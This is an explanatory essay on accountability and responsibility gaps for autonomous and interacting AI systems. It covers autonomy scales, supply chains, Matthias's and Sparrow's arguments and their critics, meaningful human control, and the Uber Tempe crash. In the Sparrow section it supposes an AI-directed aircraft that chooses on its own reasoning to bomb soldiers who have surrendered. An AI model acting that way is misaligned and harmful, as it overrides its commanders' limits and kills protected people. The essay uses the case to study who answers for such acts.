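# Why fully autonomous and freely interacting AI systems weaken accountability, and who is held responsible instead

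## What it takes for someone to answer for an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive taxis and screen loan applications. AI agents, a newer kind, pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or email. Some of these systems cause harm. Several philosophers and lawyers argue that the more a system acts without human direction, and the more freely it deals with people and other software, the harder it is to find anyone who can fairly answer for the harm. They say that blaming a machine makes little sense, and that the people behind it neither controlled nor foresaw what it did. Critics reply that people chose to build the system, sell it and switch it on, and that courts and regulators can hold them to those choices. Both camps use the words accountability, responsibility and liability, but often mean different things by them.

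### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Writers on AI often borrow their definition of accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a way to tell whether European Union officials answered to anybody. He described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined public image. The forum need not impose these consequences itself, but if none are possible, the actor is only providing information.

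This definition of accountability is narrower than everyday usage. A company that publishes its safety tests is transparent, but it is accountable for them only if somebody can question the results and act on the answers. A government that orders the company to fit a better brake is exercising control, but that isn't accountability either, because nobody has had to explain anything.

A minor crash shows how accountability differs from liability and moral responsibility. On 8 April 2025 a driverless taxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, braked too late for an approaching vehicle on the Las Vegas Strip and sideswiped it at 43 miles per hour. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, recounts that Zoox issued a software recall for 270 vehicles and suspended operations while regulators investigated the code. In terms of accountability, Zoox is the actor, the regulators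 are the forum, and an order to keep the cars off the road would be a consequence. Liability concerns who has a legal duty to pay for the damage. Under a negligence rule Zoox would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it would pay regardless. Moral responsibility concerns blame, which a person usually deserves only for something he or she had control over and could have foreseen. Perhaps no engineer at Zoox meets that test, but the company could still have to explain the crash to regulators and compensate the other driver.

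Philosophers disagree about how closely accountability depends on responsibility. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) sets out one prominent view, that nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 that computers were weakening accountability, took the looser view that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. The looser view suits AI cases better because it lets a forum summon a company before anyone has settled who was to blame. It also guards against the habit, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, of treating responsibility as only a matter of who pays compensation.

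### Autonomy and interaction come in degrees

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed three criteria for calling something an artificial agent. The first is interactivity: the system changes its state in response to a stimulus. The second is autonomy, meaning that it can also change its state without one. The third is adaptability, the ability to change the very rules by which it moves from one state to the next. A simple thermostat meets only the first. A program that learns from its results can meet all three, although the answer depends on the level of description: what looks like adaptation to a user may look like a fixed procedure to the programmer who can read the code. (Floridi and Sanders also held that such an agent can itself be accountable, a claim few others accept.)

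These criteria distinguish agents from other things but do not measure how far humans have stepped back. Engineers have long used graded scales for that. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a recent scale for AI agents. It defines autonomy by how little user involvement an agent's design calls for and names each level after the role left to the user.

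| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest steps but waits for approval | Plan and direct the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan, take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Give feedback, pause the agent, request changes |
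| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential step | Approve or refuse, supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the activity log, press an emergency off-switch |

To show that the level of autonomy is a choice, Feng and colleagues imagine giving the same model, with the same tools, the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the reading. At level 5, it finds the data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report. If the level is a choice, a company cannot attribute its product's autonomy simply to better technology, because somebody set the level and a forum can ask why.

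An agent's stated autonomy level may still overstate what the human does. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. A level 4 agent with an inattentive approver operates much like a level 5 agent.

Interaction is a separate dimension from autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator might run all day with nobody watching, which gives it high autonomy but almost no interaction. Another might have access to email, payments and the open web but ask its user before each step. A system with unrestricted interaction could take input from, learn from and act on any person, program or environment it encountered. If a system were fully autonomous, no human would direct its actions, approve them or be able to stop them in time.

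Full autonomy and free interaction are extremes that real systems approach by degrees. Even level 5 systems keep an off-switch, although it does little good if the harm takes seconds and the observer checks the log once a day. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, fully autonomous agents appear in the classifications but are not yet in operation. An argument that holds only at the extremes therefore needs a further step before it applies to any product on the market.

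### The parties behind a system, and the problem of many hands

An AI system usually has several organisations behind it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes a network of actors, each responsible for some aspect of a system's training and development. From the first component to the final user, the main parties are these:

- **Suppliers** provide training data, sensors, software libraries and ready-trained models.
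- **The developer** builds the AI model or system. Individual programmers work here, usually as employees.
- **The integrator** fits the AI into a larger product, such as a vehicle or a hiring platform, and tests the whole.
- **The deployer** puts the product to use and decides where, for whom and with what limits.
- **The supervisor** is the person who watches the system run and steps in when it goes wrong.
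- **Standards bodies and regulators** write the technical norms and enforce the law. A regulator is often the forum as well, though it can have failings of its own to answer for.

One company may fill several of these roles. When different companies fill them, each can see only so far along the supply chain, a limit that *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the accountability horizon. For example, a hospital may know who sold it a diagnostic tool but not whose model the tool uses.

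The difficulty of assigning responsibility predates AI. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to say who is responsible for an outcome because many people each contributed a little to it. Bovens observes that in public bodies, committees change and members leave before their ideas take effect, so conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can respond in four ways. It can hold the organisation itself to account. It can summon the person at the top to answer for everyone below. It can pick any member to answer for all, which is quick and usually unjust. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which Bovens thinks is morally far more adequate, though it requires the most investigation.

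The first two approaches depend on there being a single organisation with someone in charge of it. In a supply chain, the developer and the integrator are separate organisations, so the developer's chief executive cannot answer for the integrator's testing, and no one has authority over both.

Nissenbaum placed the problem of "many hands" first among four barriers to accountability for computers. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s, is a standard illustration. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a University of Texas case study, lists two software errors, a failed microswitch and fewer safety features than earlier versions. Different people contributed to these problems, and each person could regard the overdoses as mostly someone else's doing.

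The second barrier is the habit of treating software bugs as inevitable, which makes a harmful error look like nobody's fault. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because statistical systems do err at some rate. They imagine a skin-cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developer can say that the error falls within the expected 6% and the product performed as promised, even though people decided that this error rate was acceptable for release.

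The third barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal part but has no intent. The fourth is ownership without liability. The software industry claims strong property rights in its products while disclaiming liability for the harm they cause, typically in terms of service that users click through. Cooper and colleagues add that firms also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, which leaves a forum without enough facts to judge them.

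People disagree about whether these barriers can be removed. Cooper and colleagues think that better practice and law can weaken them. They recommend standards of care and audits at each stage of development, and strict liability for the parties best placed to prevent harm, so that victims do not bear the cost of an untraceable fault. They cite algorithmic bias as an encouraging precedent, because many computer scientists treated it as a problem to fix when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an intrinsic property of the models.

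*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, it argues that some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable however hard people try, because no party in them can explain itself, submit to judgement and bear consequences. This evidence can show that experts believe such arrangements exist, but not that they do. The paper also accepts that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes. A law that forces a new party into the chain would be such a change, so the paper is closer to its opponents' position than the word "unachievable" suggests.

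### Sorting out who is responsible for what

If many parties contributed in different ways, asking who is responsible will not get a single answer. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, therefore break the question up. They start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and list what can fill each place. The actor may be an AI system, an individual human or an institution. The occurrence may be a decision, an action or an omission, whether by a machine or by people, or it may be a consequence such as a death. "Is responsible for" then has four senses:

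- **Causal responsibility** means that A was a cause of O, though not necessarily the only or most important one. The test is whether A was a necessary element in some set of conditions sufficient to bring O about.
- **Role-responsibility** covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position.
- **Legal liability** exposes A to punishment or to a duty to compensate.
- **Moral responsibility** requires that A caused O, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. For A to deserve blame as well, A must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care people expect from one another.

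Porter and colleagues call this last condition moral accountability, which differs from Bovens's idea of accountability as a relationship with a forum. In their scheme, an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but it cannot have duties, incur liability or deserve blame, because the law does not recognise it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently.

They test the scheme on an invented accident at sea. An operator steering a crewless cargo vessel from shore sees that it is heading for a crewed ship. Before the operator can change course, the connection fails. The vessel switches to autonomous operation and relies on its collision-avoidance system, which combines cameras, laser ranging, radar and echo-sounders. It is raining hard, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The neural network that identifies obstacles cannot classify the other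 ship in time, so the vessel holds its course. The other ship's crew expect the cargo vessel to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. By the time they realise that it will not, they have no room to manoeuvre, and several die.

Causal responsibility is broad here. The lost connection, the salt on the cameras, the network's failure and the vessel manufacturer's earlier decision that the system was safe to install all contributed, and the scheme does not rank them. Role-responsibility is nearly as broad. In their example, Porter and colleagues assume that legal duties fall on the communications provider, the remote operator, the vessel's owner, its manufacturer, the camera maker and the technology company behind the collision-avoidance system.

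Liability narrows the list of parties who might answer for the accident, partly because a lawyer has to prove the case. To win in negligence, the families must show that a defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the deaths, and that this kind of harm fell within the duty's scope. Tracing the neural network's failure to a particular company's carelessness could be extremely complicated. Because it is much easier to show that someone neglected a camera, a claimant may be tempted to pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, however much the network contributed to the accident. In Porter and colleagues' scenario, the families win a product liability claim against the vessel manufacturer. Prosecutors might also have a case against the owner, who can commit an offence under British shipping regulations when a vessel breaks the collision rules.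 They would not need to prove intent, but the owner has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

Moral responsibility is divided differently again. The remote operator was the human closest to the accident but does not deserve blame for failing to steer, because the connection was dead. Blaming the operator anyway would create what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The operator might still deserve some blame for not radioing a warning to the other crew, if there was time to do so. The owner seems more blameworthy, having been able to clean the cameras and to foresee what dirty ones might lead to.

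The manufacturer's responsibility is hard to judge. Its network learned to recognise ships from examples, not from instructions written by engineers, and it is unreliable when a scene differs too much from those examples. Porter and colleagues leave open whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that this weakness was serious enough to kill. In their story, blame is easier to assign because the owner neglected to clean the lenses. Suppose instead that the lenses had been spotless, and the network had failed only because the other ship lay at an odd angle behind a wave. The manufacturer would have known that some such failure was likely eventually, but not which one. If that general knowledge is not enough to justify blame, the deaths fall into what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody fairly deserves it.

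## The argument that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that cases like the second version of the accident at sea, in which nobody was careless, would multiply as machines that learn came into wider use. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives.
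2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules of behaviour. Its manufacturer and its operator can therefore neither predict nor control what it will do in a given situation.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias mostly treats blame and legal liability together.

The first premise fits the way people already divide responsibility for ordinary objects. A manufacturer passes control of a device to the operator by providing a manual that describes what the device will do in normal use. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to do that. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes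 to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss.

To illustrate the second premise, he has the vehicle steer itself. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it uses these records to choose later routes. It falls into a hole again, but this time the technician gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound, that the code was correct, and that the vehicle relied on records it had gathered on Mars.

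Matthias gives three other examples. A lift that learns from traffic in its building keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. An advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. A program that looks for lung cancer cells, in places with no senior pathologist, tells healthy patients that they are ill. This last example fits the argument badly because the designers foresaw this kind of error and accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. If that choice was right, they can defend it as justified, but that defence has little to do with lack of control.

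In a footnote, Matthias grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but much of the later criticism develops it.

He also thinks that a human often cannot supervise the machine. The machine may have information that the operator lacks, or it may process too many variables too quickly for a person to follow, as a controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building might. He does not expect people to give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot explore planets or manage traffic. If he is right, society will have to accept the gap or find a new way to deal with it.

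### How programmers lose control

Matthias describes programmers as losing control gradually, a little more with each new programming technique. Programmers who write every instruction by hand fully determine the machine's behaviour. Anyone can read the code, find a mistake and trace it to its author. An expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, gives its programmer less control because the software determines the order in which the rules are applied. The programmer can still read and correct each rule.

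Neural networks take that ability away. A network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights, which nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only give it test cases and watch the results. Even testing has limited value if the system keeps learning by trial and error after release, because the behaviour that passed the test may change. Such a system also has to make errors, because it discovers which actions work by trying some that do not.

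In genetic programming, the programmer sets up an imitation of evolution in which candidate programs compete and the successful ones combine to form new candidates. A machine therefore writes the program, whereas the designer of a neural network at least chooses its structure and decides what its inputs and outputs mean. Finally, autonomous agents act out of their makers' sight, so a maker may learn of a fault only long afterwards, when it is too late to step in.

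Developers usually release today's language models with fixed weights, so the models do not keep learning in Matthias's sense. Agents built on them can still surprise their makers, because each step depends on the web pages, emails and messages the agent has already read. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that responsibility gaps can arise even with systems that do not learn, if they are opaque or complicated enough. Matthias's second premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about unpredictability in general, of which continued learning is one cause.

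### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to try when the AI does it.

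Sparrow starts with the programmers. It would be fair to blame them if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

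The commanding officer is a more natural candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that shells may land off target and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence its actions but not determine them. The more autonomous the weapon, the greater the risk of punishing the officer for a decision the officer did not make.

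The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding something morally responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would feel it was a serious wrong to punish an innocent machine. He doubts that any machine will meet this condition. If one did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

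Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He holds that in a just war somebody must be able to answer for each death, out of respect for the dead and because their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Requiring a human to approve every strike would solve the problem for a time, but he expects armed forces to abandon that rule because combat is getting faster and an enemy can attack the communication links that human approval depends on.

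Sparrow's argument requires a machine with enough autonomy to relieve the commander of responsibility, but too little to be responsible itself. His comparable example is a child soldier, who makes real decisions but is too young to be held responsible for them. The comparison may weaken his argument, since most people would blame the officer who armed the child. Sparrow could reply that the officer is guilty of using a child soldier but not of the particular killing. That would leave a responsibility gap, but a much smaller one, because somebody would be to blame for making the killing possible.

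Other critics think armed forces already have the means to close the gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the chain of command for a solution. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Relatives would then have somebody to question. The arrangement would also be fairer to that person than blame imposed without consent, although consenting would not show that he or she deserved punishment.

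### Autonomy removes control, and interaction removes foresight

Matthias and Sparrow both describe two losses. One is the loss of control over the act, which comes from autonomy. When a system decides and acts without waiting for approval, nobody can prevent the particular thing it does.

The other is the loss of foresight, which comes from interaction. Matthias imagines an office tower that hosts a week-long conference on the 34th floor. The lifts learn to wait there when idle, and after the conference they have to unlearn the habit. This behaviour depended on who had booked the building, not on an engineer's decision. In Matthias's terms, the programmer has handed part of the control over the product to its environment. A system's behaviour becomes harder to predict as it encounters more people and situations.

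People may be unable to stop a system but still able to predict its mistakes, or the reverse. A program that plans a warehouse's deliveries overnight on a closed computer runs while nobody is awake to stop it. But it works from a standard list of orders, so its makers can prevent harm by testing it on many such lists beforehand to learn what kinds of mistake it makes. Nobody can predict what an assistant that reads email from strangers will propose, but if it asks its owner before every step, an attentive owner can refuse harmful proposals. The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when a system has both wide autonomy and wide interaction, because then neither testing nor supervision works well.

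*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also proposes splitting the usual concept of a responsibility gap, which it calls defective, into two more precise concepts, one about knowledge and the other about control.

### Johnson and Bryson on human choices

Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies that a responsibility gap will open only if people choose to let it. She thinks Matthias and Sparrow treat technology as if each advance led inevitably to the next, until machines escaped human control. In practice, engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what gets built. She cites a 2012 US Department of Defense report that, in her reading, favoured robots that support human decisions over more autonomous ones. Feng and colleagues' scale of agent autonomy supports her view, since the same model can serve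 as a research assistant or work alone.

Johnson then argues that deciding to use machines nobody understands or controls is separate from deciding whether anyone must answer for them, and that people could insist somebody does. She points out that existing practices already do this. Santoro and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility always requires control, and strict liability does not require it. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that answering for risky products is part of being an engineer. Peter Asaro has reviewed legal doctrines that might extend to learning machines, such as product liability and the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs.

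This is a good reply about accountability. Johnson uses Bovens's definition, under which a forum can demand an explanation from a manufacturer whether or not the manufacturer could have predicted the robot's behaviour. It is a weaker reply to Matthias's claim about fairness. A country could decide to imprison the chief engineer after every robot accident, but that would not make the engineer deserve prison. Johnson shows that technology does not determine who must answer, which leaves open which arrangement would be just.

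Joanna Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, attacks the second premise more directly. AI is an artefact, something people make on purpose, and she holds that they are responsible for it by default. Machine learning automates only part of the design process. People still choose the learning algorithm and the training data, decide when the system is ready for release, and decide whether to keep testing it if it keeps learning. A developer can record all these decisions, and a court or regulator can ask for the records. Bryson compares this to auditing a company, where auditors look for evidence that people followed proper procedures and don't expect an account of what happened in the employees' brain cells.

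Bryson and Matthias disagree most sharply about statistics. Bryson notes that testing can reveal how likely a system is to produce each outcome, even if nobody can explain its workings, and that courts already deal with such probabilities in medicine. Matthias had already considered and dismissed this point, writing that knowing 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not rule out an error, and so does not help to say who is responsible for one. Each is right about a different question. The percentage cannot show that anyone could have prevented the executive's long wait, but it can show that the manufacturer knew roughly how often such waits would occur and decided to sell the lift anyway, as with Cooper and colleagues' imaginary cancer detector.

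Careful developers are a difficulty for Bryson, because records of sensible choices and thorough tests are evidence that they do not deserve blame. Bryson's other argument for this case is that fines and prison cannot deter a machine, so the person who chooses to let it run autonomously must face the penalty when it breaks the law. That is a good reason to make a company pay, since the prospect of paying encourages care, but a much weaker reason to imprison someone who took every reasonable precaution.

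### Blame for releasing an unpredictable machine

Matthias's footnote about selling lifts without warnings suggests a further reply. Even if nobody could control what a machine did, somebody released it knowing that it was unpredictable, and may deserve blame for that. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, compares this to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver cannot control the car during the seizure, but knew about the risk, could weigh it against the wish to drive, and set off. The chapter concludes that a person can be responsible for a harm they could not control when it happened.

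The same reasoning applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. The commander does not know whether it will kill civilians, or which ones, but knows that it might. A commander who never considered the possibility is no less responsible, because considering it was part of the job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci extend this to a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, and to the head of a road safety agency who allows it. They are less sure about the individuals who develop the technology, who have less power over the decision to release it. On this view, blame shifts from programmers towards executives and officials.

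The epilepsy example is persuasive partly because the driver seems reckless, but releasing an unpredictable machine is not always reckless. Suppose that a company tests a driverless car extensively and finds that it crashes half as often as human drivers do. The company knows that the car will eventually kill someone, just as anyone who builds a motorway knows that people will die on it. If the release was reasonable, the company is answerable for the death because it knew the risk, but it is not to blame. The chapter itself calls responsible people only "candidates" for punishment, and allows that they may not deserve any.

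The chapter also treats the user, including the occupant of a self-driving car, as the most obvious culprit. That is hard to accept when the occupant is a taxi passenger, who cannot test the software and has no say in how the car drives. Blaming the passenger would create another moral crumple zone. The argument applies much better to the company that operates the taxi.

Whether there is a responsibility gap also depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm to deserve blame for it. There is never a gap if it is enough to know that something will go wrong one day, and there is nearly always one if the person must foresee the exact event. The chapter sensibly uses a standard between these two, which is whether people could foresee the kind of accident. The makers of a self-driving car, for example, can foresee that it may hit a cyclist or drive into a crowd.

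Such a list is manageable for a car, which can do only a limited number of things, but it is much longer for an agent that can write software, spend money and send messages to strangers. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences, so this reply deals better with the loss of control than with the loss of foresight. Defenders of the reply can add that giving a system so much freedom is itself reckless. That is plausible when the agent has access to a power station, but less so when the worst outcome anyone could reasonably have imagined was a few hours of lost time.

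### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame is only one of at least four things that can go missing when people rely on AI.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | An automated car crashes, and no individual could have predicted or prevented it |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who used AI cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
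| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to a public forum | A government agency relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits |

A gap in one kind of responsibility need not mean a gap in the others. A company may have to explain a harm for which nobody deserves blame, as with the Zoox crash. Conversely, an official who knowingly buys a benefits system that no one in the agency understands may clearly be to blame, while the claimants it rejects still cannot find out why they were rejected.

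Some philosophers conclude that a gap in blame alone is not a serious problem. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI will cause some harms for which nobody is culpable, just as bridges sometimes collapse even though their engineers took all reasonable precautions. People tolerate such failures if the technology reduces risk overall, does not expose any individual to more risk than necessary, and fails as rarely as current technology allows.

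Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but do not think the comparison with bridges settles which ones. Engineers have an established idea of reasonable care for a bridge, but people are still arguing about what reasonable care should mean for AI. They also worry that a standard based on what is technically feasible would let engineers judge themselves. They note that courts used to rely on doctors' opinions to decide what counted as medical negligence, but have been moving away from this.

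*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives another reason not to worry too much. It argues that punishment serves to prevent further harm and to affirm the victim's worth, and that there are other ways of doing both. For example, a programmer can repair a hiring algorithm that ignores women's applications, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier. But the hiring example does not explain why the company would pay for the repair, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people will have less reason to take care if they can regularly escape blame. The funeral would not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks that relatives are owed an explanation as well as a ceremony.

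Compensation without proof of fault would help victims, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that it would be enough. A rich company may pay and carry on as before, and the law usually ignores risky conduct until it causes provable harm. For medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect, Nyholm and Lang suggest that the people involved should voluntarily take some responsibility for outcomes they are not strictly to blame for. A hospital that did so could give patients somebody to turn to. However, the organisations with the most to lose from a voluntary scheme have the strongest reason not to join it.

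### Meaningful human control

These replies all look for someone to answer for a machine that is already in use. Another approach is to design machines so that someone can always answer for what they do. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and several governments called for "meaningful human control" without explaining in detail what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

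Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of human responsibility. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose severe phobia prevents them from going outdoors to help an injured neighbour fails the first test, because even a strong reason does not move them. Someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the two tests to autonomous systems, which they treat as part of the process by which people act.

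The first condition, **tracking**, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if either were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon could likewise pass its trials by responding to something that merely tends to accompany enemy soldiers.

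The second condition, **tracing**, requires at least one person involved in the system's design, development or use who can fairly answer for what it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say this person must understand what the system can and cannot do, know that they can legitimately be blamed for it, and be able to live up to that role. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but the responsibility traces back to their decision to drink. Responsibility can also trace back to other people. Pilots should check that their aircraft will let them avoid a collision, but they depend on designers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people did their job badly and left the pilot unable to avoid a collision, that person is responsible.

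Neither condition requires a human to watch the system all the time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that an unsupervised car could remain under meaningful human control if it drove in a dedicated lane, with signs it could read and fairly predictable traffic. They doubt that the same is possible on a present-day battlefield, or for a system that can reprogram itself in unforeseen ways. Their examples suggest that designers can give a system a good deal of autonomy if they restrict what it interacts with.

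The approach does not specify whose reasons a system should track, and people will disagree about that. A system could also meet both conditions while serving a bad purpose, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. Nor is it clear from the approach who should answer when a company releases a system that fails the conditions and somebody gets hurt. If the company should have known that the system failed them, it deserves blame for taking an unreasonable risk. If it could not have known, the original problem of finding someone responsible remains.

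### What follows if the premises are true

If Matthias's premises are true, nobody deserves blame for a machine's harmful act when no one could control or foresee it and no one was careless in building, releasing or supervising the machine. Such acts are possible, and they may become more common as AI systems gain autonomy and deal with more people and software. But it does not follow that nobody deserves blame for an earlier decision, such as selling the machine without a warning, or that nobody must explain the harm or pay for it. Matthias extends his conclusion to legal liability, though strict liability is a clear counterexample. Sparrow's conclusion that autonomous weapons are unethical needs another premise, that somebody must deserve blame for each wrongful death in war. If somebody only has to answer for each death, a commander who agreed in advance to do so might satisfy him.

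The critics object to different parts of the argument. Santoro and colleagues deny that responsibility always requires control. The handbook chapter denies only that responsibility requires control at the time of the harm, and still requires knowledge of the risk. Bryson rejects the second premise because she thinks the makers of a learning machine keep control of the decisions that matter. Johnson mainly disputes the assumption that the technology itself determines who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Matthias that responsibility requires control, but think people can design autonomous machines to remain under human control.

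None of these objections shows that a careful company could foresee everything a freely interacting agent might do. Whether a real accident falls into a responsibility gap therefore depends largely on its facts, especially what the people involved knew, what they could have found out and whether they had time to act.

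## Two car crashes: the Uber safety driver and the Tesla verdict

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat, watch the car and take over if it went wrong. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, called Herzberg's death the first on record involving a self-driving vehicle.

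Most of the facts come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving software, a laser scanner, radar and cameras. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the car hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

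| Seconds before impact | Classification | Software's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
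| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plans to slow down gradually |

Uber's engineers had not accounted for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so the software did not predict that Herzberg would keep walking into the car's lane. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each time it changed Herzberg's classification, it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.

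Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay started. If the car could still avoid a collision after the delay without exceeding a set limit on braking force, it would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Vasquez therefore heard the alarm only a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

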